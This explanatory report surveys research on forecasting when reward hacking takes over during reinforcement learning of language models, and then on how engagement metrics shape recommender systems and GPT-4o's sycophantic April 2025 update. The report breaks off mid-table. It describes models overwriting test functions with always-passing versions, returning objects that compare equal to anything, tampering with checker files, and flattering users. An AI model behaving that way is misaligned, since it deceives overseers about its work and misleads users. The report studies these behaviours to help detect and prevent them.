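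| Word | Starting rate | Steps until half the stories contained it | Simple formula with k = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 23 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 28 |

The formula fits "forgotten" and "midnight" well, and each halving of the starting rate adds about three steps. When the starting rate was below 1%, takeover took much longer than the formula predicts. Each training step used 128 stories, so at a rate of 0.16% only about one batch in five would contain "Tuesday". Prime Intellect likewise attributes the delay to an early search phase. "Tuesday" also fits badly into a forest story. Rewarding it changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points, because the model began writing different kinds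 of stories. "Copper" fitted in more easily, as in a copper key or copper-coloured leaves.

The starting rates are uncertain. They match 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535 occurrences in 640 stories. If Prime Intellect used 640 stories, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9% for "Tuesday" and from 0.1% to 1.4% for "ocean". The three rarest words may be ranked in the wrong order.

Prime Intellect concludes that no starting rate is low enough to be safe, because rare behaviours can still take over, though more slowly. Even if a developer finds no gaming in 640 samples, the true rate could be almost 0.5%, and "ocean" took over from a starting rate of 0.47% in 44 steps.

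The experiment tested no behaviour rarer than 0.16%, though, and some behaviours must be too rare to take over in practice. A 100-step run with 128 stories per step produces 12,800 stories. If a behaviour has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in each story, it has about a 1 in 78,000 chance of appearing at all during the run. But nobody can confirm such a low rate by counting, and training on other things might raise it.

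Prime Intellect then kept the word the same and varied the task. The model wrote short texts on topics such as the benefits of exercise, and automatic checks tested whether each text met requirements such as having exactly five sentences or no commas. The model's reward was a weighted average of its score on the task and a hidden reward for using the word "silver".

| How the task was scored | Task score during training | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
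|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

"Silver" spread fastest when the task was nearly impossible or already solved. In both cases, the texts in a group get much the same task score, so their total scores differ mainly by whether they contain the hidden word. When the task score can still improve, good texts without "silver" can outscore worse texts that contain it. This also explains why banning the letter v, which should have ruled out "silver", encouraged it. Many ordinary words contain a v, so the ban made it harder to raise the task score.

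Telling the model not to write about metals also unexpectedly made the onset earlier, moving it from step 64 to step 41, perhaps because the instruction made metals more prominent in the prompt.

Prime Intellect gives one onset for each condition, so differences of a few steps may be due to chance. Onset took 58 steps in one experiment and 64 in another, though both appear to use the same ordinary set-up. The gap between 38 and 77 steps is less likely to be due to chance.

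### Why a higher starting rate can mean a later takeover

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) report a seemingly opposite result in *SimHack*. When they trained models on coding problems with a loophole, a model with a higher starting rate of gaming sometimes took much longer to reach onset. Onset also varied widely for the same starting model across different *recipes*. A recipe specifies the problems and their order, the number of answers per problem, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model.

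Both results can be true, because the starting rate determines how far gaming has to grow, while the recipe and the model determine how fast it grows. Prime Intellect changed only the word between its forest runs, so k probably stayed similar and the starting rate was a useful guide. Deng and colleagues changed other things too. In the simple formula, gaming that starts at 0.1% takes over after 23 steps if k is 0.3, while gaming that starts at 1% takes 46 steps if k is 0.1. Starting rates are therefore useful for comparing behaviours within one recipe, but poor for comparing recipes or models.

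A starting rate can also mislead if it includes attempts that don't work. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let two small models rewrite the function that tested their code. Many answers included a rewritten test from the first step, but most of these attempts failed because the new tests still contained checks that the model's own code couldn't pass. The models then shifted towards solving the problems honestly, and extrapolating from the trend at step 15 would have led to the prediction that gaming was dying out. From about step 25, the models went back to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that always passed, and this took over. The same pattern appeared across five repetitions with each model.

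Honest success again affected whether and when the models returned to gaming. When the problems were easier, one of the two models kept solving them and never returned to gaming. When Wu and Tang limited the number of correct answers that could contribute to each training step, both models returned to gaming sooner.

Two models can both start reinforcement learning with almost no gaming and still differ greatly in how much they game later. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models arithmetic puzzles that they could either solve or get past by tampering with the files that defined and checked them. Only two took up tampering during reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which involved tampering. These models still began reinforcement learning with almost no tampering,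 but several took it up within 100 steps, and two reached peaks of 80% to 90%. In a separate test with three small models, tampering began earlier when a larger share of the examples involved it.

Examples of exploits in fine-tuning data may also help a forecaster predict which exploit a model will use. A fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters overrode the checking function, much as o4-mini had sometimes done. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to tamper without any examples changed the puzzle's target number instead. The models' different sizes may partly explain why their exploits differed, but a developer can easily search fine-tuning data for exploits before a run begins.

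Researchers can also measure whether training is pushing a model towards gaming or away from it. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from models that already gamed the tests in about a quarter of their answers. During training, a stronger checker audited some of the answers, and any gaming it caught received a lower reward. The researchers took a fixed sample of answers at the start and added up the advantages that the gamed ones would get. The sign of the total shows whether the next update favours gaming (positive) or discourages it (negative).

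The sign of this total correctly predicted whether gaming would be suppressed in 33 of 39 runs. The researchers had registered predictions in advance for 16 of those runs, and 13 were correct. The size of the total was less useful, since an auditing method that improved it later did worse in training.

### Before training: simulate the run

Deng and colleagues built a simulator, also called SimHack, to account for the whole recipe. For each training problem, it tracks the probability that an answer is correct, games the tests, or does neither, without modeling the billions of parameters in a language model. The starting probabilities come from answers sampled from the model before reinforcement learning.

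In the main experiment, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests would evaluate the code but didn't show it. A model could get full marks by writing its own run_tests that always passed. Deng and colleagues labeled answers using a full set of real tests. They counted an answer as gaming if it included a harmful version of run_tests, even if the rest of the code was correct.

At each simulated step, SimHack selects problems according to the recipe and randomly draws answers using the current probabilities. It gives these answers advantages, as GRPO would, and then updates the probabilities for every problem. It works with the log odds of gaming, and of being correct, relative to the "neither" category. Let Δ be how far training has moved one of these log odds. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is:

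new Δ = Δ + ρ(AΔ + b)

Here ρ depends on the learning rate, A strengthens or weakens earlier changes, and b adds new ones. A and b depend on the answers drawn for all the problems in that step, so a gamed answer to one problem can make gaming more likely on another.

For example, suppose the model starts with a 20% chance of solving a problem, a 1% chance of gaming it and a 79% chance of doing neither. If training raises the log odds of a correct answer by 1 and the log odds of gaming by 4, the chances become 29%, 29% and 42%. Raising the log odds of gaming by 1 more increases the chance of gaming to 53% and cuts the chance of a correct answer to 19%.

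SimHack learns how A and b respond to the answers from records of real runs. Deng and colleagues fitted it to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes not used in the fitting. They simulated each recipe 100 times because the onset varies by chance even within a recipe.

For comparison, they did ten real runs of each of the eight recipes and repeatedly split the ten into two sets of five, using one set to predict the other. SimHack's median onset was off by 11.3% on average, while predictions from five real runs were off by 23.5%. Its rank correlation with the true order of the recipes was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the real runs.

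A simulation can predict real runs better than other real runs do, partly because the median of five runs is noisy. Both sets of five also come from the same ten runs, so if one set happens to contain the late ones, the other is left with the early ones. Even someone who knew the typical onset across all ten would miss each set's median by roughly half of 23.5%, or about 12%. SimHack's error is therefore about as small as this test could have shown.

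Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one recipe, which used a lower learning rate. Most of its runs, real and simulated, probably never reached onset, in which case the researchers recorded the last step as the onset. Without this recipe, the average errors would be 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the other method, so SimHack's advantage doesn't depend on it.

A cautious developer may care more about an unusually early onset than about the typical one. SimHack had less of an advantage in predicting early onsets. Deng and colleagues scored predictions of the step by which a fifth of runs would reach onset, with a heavier penalty for predicting it too late. The average loss was 0.079 for SimHack and 0.083 for the five real runs. SimHack did better on four recipes and worse on three.

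The 10 small runs took about 133 hours of processor time in total, while one run of the larger model took about 49. Measuring the starting probabilities took further computation, because the researchers sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems. That is about a million answers, roughly 20 times as many as a typical run of the larger model generates. A developer needs to do this only once per starting model, so SimHack makes most sense for comparing many recipes.

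Deng and colleagues used it to choose the order of the training problems. They designed several orders by hand to delay gaming, picked the four that looked best in simulation, and tried them in real training. Gaming began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders, such as random or easiest first. Before gaming began, the models also legitimately solved 4.7% more problems, in relative terms.

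This succeeded in delaying gaming, but it's unclear how much the simulator contributed, because the researchers didn't train with the designs that SimHack had rejected, which might have worked just as well. Across the eight orders, the reported rank correlation between simulated and real onset was 0.79. A simulator that placed the four chosen orders after the four ordinary ones, but ranked them at random within each group, would average 0.76.

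The simulations and real runs also suggest which training recipes are risky. Sampling more answers per problem can make gaming start earlier, probably because the exploit is then more likely to appear among them. If 0.1% of answers game the metric, at least one gaming answer appears in 1.6% of groups of 16, but in 6.2% of groups of 64. Gaming also started earlier when easy problems came first than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that putting easy problems first leaves the hard ones until late in the run, when few honest answers can compete with gaming.

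They studied a second loophole that let an answer pass by satisfying only the examples shown in the prompt. At first, ordinary faulty code passed this way fairly often, while deliberate hard-coding of the expected outputs was much rarer. But hard-coding eventually took over, so a forecaster who picked the most common early exploit would have been wrong.

### During training: estimate exploits too rare to count

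SimHack starts from measured rates, which are hard to get for very rare behaviours. A developer would need about a million samples to see a one-in-a-million behaviour once on average. *Importance sampling* needs fewer samples because it makes the behaviour artificially common and then corrects the estimate for that change.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that importance sampling, which oversamples inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for doing so, worked better on small models than ordinary sampling or extrapolating from the model's internal activity. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely a model is to misbehave on a sample of prompts, fits a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extends it to much larger numbers of prompts. Both studies deal with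 fixed models, but forecasting when gaming will start requires knowing how the probability changes during training.

In April 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried importance sampling on a model in training. It used coding problems with several kinds of planted loophole. It first fine-tuned a copy of the model, the *donor*, on solutions that exploited the loopholes. It then took the opening words of the donor's reasoning and had the original model continue from there. This made exploits more common, so each one had to count for less:

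estimated rate = average of (1 if the answer exploits the loophole, 0 if not) × (chance that the model writes this opening) / (chance that the donor writes it)

For example, if the donor is 1,000 times as likely as the model to write an opening, an exploit that follows that opening counts as one thousandth of an exploit.

Early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. At the first checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), the estimated rate was 3 in a billion and the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. Later estimates were much closer but still unreliable, and some exceeded 100%. EleutherAI found one reason by reading the early exploits. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of them had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning. The model was trying to solve the problem and produced exploitative code by accident. The donor's openings led to deliberate exploits, so the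 method missed accidental ones, the most common kind.

The trends in the estimates were more useful. EleutherAI measured how steeply the estimates rose over the first few checkpoints and used this to predict which kinds of exploit would later appear in more than 10% of answers. With checkpoints up to step 14, the six cases that passed 10% all had steeper trends than the ten that didn't.

EleutherAI considers this test too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on other material, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model that was learning to exploit from models that weren't. The other two negatives and all six positives came from the model trained on exploits. A random ranking of those eight cases would place both negatives below all six positives one time in 28.

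The training also used supervised fine-tuning on examples of exploits rather than reinforcement learning. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* explains that earlier attempts to get Qwen 3 models to exploit loopholes through reinforcement learning had worked very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt told the models to look for exploits. Yet Deng and colleagues had no such difficulty with smaller Qwen 3 models. Their loophole worked on every problem, while EleutherAI's problems had 26 kinds of exploit, so a success on one problem may have taught EleutherAI's models less about the next. If so, an onset measured with one planted loophole may be of little use for predicting the onset in a training set with many different ones.

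A developer could estimate the level before training, but that estimate was the unreliable one. Estimating the trend requires at least two checkpoints from the run itself and examples of the exploit to train a donor.

### During training: test what the model knows about its grader

A model may learn which wrong answers its grader accepts before it starts giving them. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) tested whether this knowledge, which the paper calls PRIME, could be used to predict gaming. The main experiment trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on incomplete tests with three known loopholes. One of them let the model pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything.

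At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions that passed the incomplete tests but failed the real ones. They asked the model whether each solution was correct, whether a limited grader would accept it, and how it could pass despite failing the task. Two other models scored each answer from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of solutions for which the model got at least 4 on all three questions.

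Clear answers about correctness became common first, around step 27, followed by predictions of the grader's verdict at step 47 and explanations of the exploit at step 103. Gaming passed 25% of outputs, the study's threshold for onset, around step 164. The overall PRIME score reached 0.35 at about step 124, so a developer would have had roughly 40 steps' warning.

The PRIME score also helped predict later gaming beyond what the current rate of gaming could. Checkpoints that gamed the tests in under 5% of answers but had a high score reached 37% after 20 more steps. Those that gamed the tests in 15% to 30% of answers but had a low score reached only 25%.

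In another experiment, Beigi and colleagues took a model that was already gaming the tests and trained it with the real tests for 80 steps. Gaming fell from 40% to 3%, but the PRIME score hardly changed. When they switched back to the incomplete tests, gaming passed 25% again after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A developer who measured only the 3% rate would have had no reason to expect such a fast return.

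The PRIME score is somewhat indirect evidence of what a model knows. Under the scoring instructions, a judgement of correctness should be clear and specific but need not be right, so a model can do well on the first question by confidently calling a bad solution correct. The wording of the second question also suggests that a limited grader might exist. Models don't always use the exploits they know about, either. One version of Llama had the highest PRIME score in a comparison of models, 0.82, but gamed the tests less than the other instruction-tuned models did.

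Beigi and colleagues chose the 0.35 threshold to describe runs they had already completed. A developer who used it on a new run would be testing the forecast for the first time, and the lead could be longer or shorter than 40 steps.

Measurements of the model's internal activity rose a few steps before its answers to the questions did. But the researchers worked out what to measure from a checkpoint at step 200, after gaming had taken over. A developer would therefore need an earlier run in which gaming had already taken over, while the questions work with any checkpoint of the current run.

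### Known loopholes and working detectors

In all of these experiments, the researchers had planted the loophole or already knew about it, and they could tell when a model used it. Prime Intellect only had to search for a word. Deng and colleagues and Beigi and colleagues could compare the tests the model could game with more complete ones. EleutherAI had a secure checker for every problem, and its donor learned from examples of the exploits EleutherAI was trying to predict. None of these methods can predict when a kind of gaming that nobody knows to look for will take over.

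Detector errors can shift the forecast even when the loophole is known. Suppose 0.1% of answers game the tests, and the detector catches all of them but also flags 1% of honest answers. The measured rate is then 1.1%, and about ten in eleven flagged answers are honest. In the simple formula with k = 0.23, this error moves the predicted onset from step 30 to step 20.

Missed cases are worse because SimHack counts a gamed answer as correct if it also passes the full tests, so a takeover by gaming would look like the model improving. A developer can check for this by having people read a sample of the answers labelled correct, especially on problems where the pass rate is rising quickly.

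The models in these experiments were also far smaller than leading systems, and even among small models, size can determine whether gaming appears at all. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gamed the tests in 8% of answers by the end of training, while one with 7 billion gamed them in 48%. SimHack could learn from a model with 0.6 billion parameters only because that model found the loophole. If the small model never finds the loophole, its runs contain no gaming to learn from, and a developer could easily mistake that for evidence that the larger run is safe.

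## Predicting what engagement metrics will do to users

A *recommender* is a system that chooses which posts or videos each user sees. Companies usually train it to increase *engagement*, such as clicks, viewing time or replies. Engagement is a less stable metric than a coding model's tests, which stay the same while the model learns to pass them. Users change their habits in response to what they see, and the people who make the content learn what the recommender promotes and produce more of it. Forecasting the effects of an engagement metric therefore requires forecasting how both groups will react.

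### How a recommender turns clicks into a ranking

A typical recommender predicts how likely a user is to take each of several actions on a post, multiplies each chance by a weight, and adds up the results. It puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

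The weights in an engagement metric can matter more than the number of people who react. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Rachel Metz, CNN, 2021) lists the points that Facebook assigned to interactions in early 2018. The table applies some of these points to two invented posts, each seen by 100 people.

| Action | Points each | Photo of a dog | Attack on a politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30 | 5 |
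| Emoji reaction | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Comment of about five words or more | 30 | 1 | 4 |
| Total points | | 70 | 165 |

The dog gets almost twice as many reactions, but the attack gets more than twice as many points. (Facebook also multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.3 for strangers.)

Before launching a new engagement formula, a company can check it against stored data to see, for example, how accurately it predicts comments. But people wrote the posts in that data under the old formula, so the check can't show what they will write under the new one.

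Companies also run *A/B tests*, which give a new version to a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. These tests show how users react in the first days or weeks, but they miss most of the reaction from content producers. Suppose 1% of users get the new ranking, and an angrier style doubles a publisher's reach among them. The publisher's total reach rises by only 1%, too little to notice. After a full launch, the same style doubles the publisher's total reach, which gives it a strong reason to adopt the style.

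### YouTube's switch from views to watch time

In early 2011 Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations at YouTube, where the team had trained its recommender to maximise clicks. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* gives Goodrow's account of the results. A user looking for footage of a fight would click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The user would then try more videos, and the system counted every click as a success.

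YouTube's engineers therefore discovered this route by watching the system run. In September 2011 Goodrow emailed the company's leaders to propose watch time as the goal instead. Persuading them took another six months, according to Corby-Tuech's *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, which summarises the story from John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*.

YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), a notice to creators from the week before the switch, is the clearest record of what the company expected. It predicted that videos people kept watching would become more prominent and that others would lose views over time. It also said that a video's length didn't matter.

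On March 15, 2012, daily views fell by about 20%. The notice had correctly predicted the direction of the change for videos that people abandoned, but it gave no figure for the whole site. Goodrow recalled alternating between pride and panic until the data showed that just as many people were visiting and that watch time was rising. His account suggests the team expected views to fall but wasn't sure what else would happen. He told this story after the change had succeeded, though, so it is weaker evidence than the notice of what the team believed at the time.

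Creators soon tried to game the new metric by changing the length of their videos. Later in 2012, YouTube reported in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* that some had made their videos shorter so that more viewers would finish them, while others had made theirs longer to collect more minutes. It said neither tactic was reliable, because the system favoured videos that led to longer viewing sessions overall. YouTube had expected creators to ask about length, but it learned of these tactics from the creators themselves.

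The same post treated more watching as a sign of happier viewers. Goodrow later qualified this in *On YouTube's recommendation system*, written for YouTube, with the example of staying up late watching random videos. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict the ratings of people who don't answer. Goodrow's explanation came years after the launch, so it doesn't show that anyone at YouTube foresaw the problem in 2012. Low-value content also doesn't always raise watch time. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

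Lawsuits over harm to young users have since made internal documents public. Tech Oversight's *YouTube* (2026), an advocacy group's selection of court exhibits, includes a 2018 estimate that about 10% of YouTube's users aged 13 to 24, or 32 million people, habitually watched for more than two hours a day. In a 2019 strategy paper, staff wrote that encouraging more frequent daily use was "not well aligned" with their work on digital wellbeing. These documents show what some employees knew six or seven years after the switch, not what anyone predicted beforehand.

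One exhibit does date from 2012. It is a June email in which an employee wrote that the "goal is not viewership, it's viewer addiction". But the email came three months after the ranking change, and Newswav reports that it was about a new app. None of Tech Oversight's extracts is about the March decision.

Goodrow testified in Los Angeles in February 2026 that YouTube "is not designed to maximize time" (Channels TV, *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction*, 2026). The plaintiff's lawyer pointed to the company's goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. YouTube's leaders set that goal in the fall of 2012 (Efrati, *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*), so it also came after the ranking change. YouTube has appealed the verdict (Huamani, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform*, 2026).

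### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's change is better documented, because former employee Frances Haugen disclosed thousands of pages of internal material in 2021. During 2017, people commented, liked and reshared less. The company decided to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), the points system in the table above, and gave its researchers a little over a month to choose the weights.

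Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. It also used experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments to estimate how many more posts people wrote as a result. The weights therefore reflected both what users valued and what led them to post more. A spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook tested three versions on a subset of users before launch.

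Mark Zuckerberg publicly predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook and that the remaining time would be more valuable to them. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on the internal documents, reports that time spent did decline. But Metz describes a research note that lists time spent looking at News Feed among the things that rose in 2018, so the result may depend on how Facebook measured time. The prediction about value did worse, as many users in repeated surveys that summer felt that the quality of their feeds had decreased.

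At least one journalist predicted the main problem at the outset. In January 2018 Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would favour posts that sparked conversation. Fred Vogelstein's Wired article on the announcement, *Facebook Tweaks Newsfeed to Favor Content from Friends, Family*, reports that Mosseri acknowledged posts with long angry rants would get a boost. Vogelstein predicted that people who wanted to game the feed would get their friends to write long, angry comments.

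Vogelstein correctly identified the loophole and nearly predicted how it would be exploited. Publishers and political parties could provoke strangers, so they didn't need to recruit their friends. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that fall about the success of a BuzzFeed post mocking white people, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%.

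Many users also told Facebook in its own survey that they placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Facebook still gave a plain reshare five times as many points as a like, and a reshare with a substantial comment thirty times as many. Its data scientists later concluded that the heavy weight on reshares had amplified angry voices. Anyone who compared the survey answers with the weights, as the incentive theory described earlier recommends, would have had a reason to question the points for reshares, although the answers gave no sign that the result would be more anger.

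The internal warnings that Metz and the Journal reporters describe all came after launch. By April 2018 Facebook had found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day, and by September it had adopted a different mix with more video in 11 countries. That November an employee found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and saw the same pattern for 13 other publishers and domains. The reports from political parties followed in April 2019. James Barnes, a former employee, said the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire.

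These documents don't show how much of the anger the ranking caused. Political parties had an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their own negative campaigns. Insults and threats on public Spanish pages about politics rose by 43% in 15 months, but that period followed clashes over Catalan independence. Facebook had better evidence about reshares. When it reduced the weight on predicted reshares and comments further down the sharing chain for posts about health and civic issues, false content spread less in early tests.

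### Comparing what people engage with and what they want

Milli and colleagues designed a study of Twitter to separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of whom users choose to follow. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked timeline. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants answered questions about both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order.

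The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. After reading them, people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about those opponents.

Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the most recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. A company looking only at total time, or even at average satisfaction, would therefore have seen an improvement and missed the problem with political content.

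Before collecting the data, Milli and colleagues registered five predictions, and the results supported four. The fifth was that readers would feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, since a platform should learn to keep the rankings that bring people back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had years of earlier social media studies to draw on, which someone forecasting the effects of a new kind of product wouldn't have.

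Ranking by what users say they want could fix some of this, but it has its own side effects. In the study, the ten tweets each person most wanted, out of roughly 20, contained less anger and hostility. But most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and tweets from the other side became rarer.

The study has important limits for a forecaster. It compares two sets of tweets at one moment, when Twitter's ranking had already influenced whom people followed and what they wrote. If people had learned to write angrier tweets because anger got attention, even the most recent tweets would be angrier than without the ranking, and the comparison would understate the ranking's full effect. On the other hand, a bad feeling after reading a tweet may not last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and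 Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking on political polarisation over periods of up to three months, though those experiments also left out any changes in what people posted.

### When more engagement makes users worse off

A platform usually sees what people do and has to infer what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models users whose choices in the moment conflict with what they want on reflection. In the model, some changes to a platform's content that increase engagement make users happier, while others make them less happy.

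A simplified example shows why engagement alone can't distinguish the two. Suppose someone opens a video app that has m videos worth watching that day. Each gives a net benefit of 2, after counting the time it takes. Every video after that wastes time and costs 1. Once the good videos run out, impulse draws the user into another one with probability p each time, until the user stops. The expected number of wasted videos is then p/(1 − p), so:

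videos watched = m + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = 2m − p/(1 − p)

If m is 5 and p is 0.5, the user watches 6 videos on average and gets a benefit of 9. The company could improve the app by finding 5 more good videos, which would raise viewing to 11 and the benefit to 19. Or it could make the app harder to put down by raising p to 0.86, which would also raise viewing to 11 but lower the benefit to 4. An A/B test that measures viewing would show the same increase for both changes.

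Suppose the company keeps raising p. At 0.9, the user watches 14 videos and gets a benefit of only 1. At 0.92, viewing would reach 16.5 videos, but the benefit would be negative, so a user who recognises this will delete the app. In Kleinberg and colleagues' fuller model, engagement likewise rises steadily until users suddenly quit. A forecaster who extends the engagement trend would predict continued growth just before users leave.

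The model gives a reason to measure something other than engagement in the moment, such as whether users say the time was well spent. It doesn't provide a value of p for a real app or identify which content will raise it, so a company would have to estimate both from its own users.

### Choosing a metric that predicted the long term

Companies that run many A/B tests can forecast long-term effects using short-term measurements that predicted long-term outcomes in the past. One version of this method is the *surrogate index*, developed by the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang. An analyst fits a formula that predicts long-term outcomes from early behaviour, using data on users whose long-term outcomes the company already knows. In a new test, the analyst applies the formula to each user's behaviour in the first days or weeks and compares the average prediction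 for the new version with that for the old one.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checks this method on Netflix tests that included 1,098 groups of users. The researchers used 14 days of data on an outcome to predict effects on that same outcome at day 63. The statistical conclusions matched those from the actual day-63 data about 95% of the time.

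That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most product changes have no clear effect. The researchers also looked at changes that deserved a launch, meaning that they had a significant positive effect on day 63. The 14-day forecast found 65% of these, and 79% of the changes it recommended deserved a launch. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 changes deserved a launch. The forecast would miss 35 of them and wrongly recommend about 17 others, so it would agree with the day-63 results about 95% of the time. A company that never launched anything would agree with them 90% of the time.

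Following the forecast is still far better than launching nothing, and some of the 17 extra launches might be good changes whose benefits were too small to detect. But a user who gradually comes to regret a habit may not have left by day 63.

Netflix has also used past tests to choose between metrics. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company took 123 earlier tests and estimated, for each candidate metric, the total long-term gain if it had used that metric to decide which changes to launch. Netflix adopted the winning metric and has since calculated it for 257 tests, according to the paper. A company that uses this method can justify its trust in a metric by showing how well that metric would have worked in the past.

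### The surrogate paradox

A change can raise a metric and still make people worse off on average, even when people who score higher on that metric are better off. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. In the example below, a video service changes its ranking to suit its heaviest viewers. The metric is weekly hours watched, and the goal is for subscribers to stay for a year.

| Group | Share of users | Hours, old ranking | Hours, new ranking | Stay, old ranking | Stay, new ranking |
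|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy viewers | 80% | 10 | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Light viewers | 20% | 2 | 1 | 80% | 50% |
| Everyone | 100% | 8.4 | 9.8 | 96% | 90% |

In the example, average viewing rises by 17%, but the share of subscribers who leave rises from 4% to 10%. Watching more never makes anyone more likely to leave, but the heavy viewers gain the most hours, and they were going to stay anyway.

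In a straight-line fit to the old data, each extra hour of viewing goes with a rise of 2.5 percentage points in the share of subscribers who stay. Average viewing rose by 1.4 hours, so the forecast would be a rise of 3.5 points, but the share actually fell by 6 points.

A better formula can fix this version of the problem. If the company had enough past data on people who watched for one hour, it could learn that only half of them stay, apply that figure to each light viewer, and correctly forecast 90%. It could also look at each group separately. *PROXIMA* (2026) describes an auditing method that searches for groups of users in which a metric fails.

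A formula based on hours can't account for a change's other effects on the goal. Suppose a new ranking promotes misleading titles, which add an hour of viewing but make people trust the service less. If an extra hour normally raises the share of users who stay by 1 point and the loss of trust lowers it by 4, the formula predicts a gain of 1 point, but the share falls by 3. The surrogate index assumes that a change affects the long-term outcome only through the early behaviour the company measured. The company can make this assumption more plausible by measuring more, such as complaints or survey answers, but can't prove it from viewing data alone.

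Past experiments are also a poor guide to changes unlike any the company has tried. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, lists new products and radical changes among the cases where early values of an outcome may poorly predict its later values. Netflix chose its 123 tests because they resembled the ones it planned to run next.

A stronger optimiser is likely to choose settings outside the range a company has already tried. Suppose sending n notifications a day changes long-term visits by n − 0.1n², in arbitrary units. A company that has tested up to two notifications finds a gain of 1.6, or 0.8 per notification. A straight-line forecast for 12 notifications then predicts a gain of 9.6, but the formula gives a loss of 2.4. A human product team might never have tried 12, but software that searches thousands of settings for the highest predicted score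 could easily choose it. The company can test for this weakness by fitting its index to the smaller changes in its records and checking how well the index predicts the results of the largest ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot developers now use similar signals. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail the evidence the company had before release.

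The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

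| Evidence before release | What it indicated | How OpenAI treated it |
|---|---|---|
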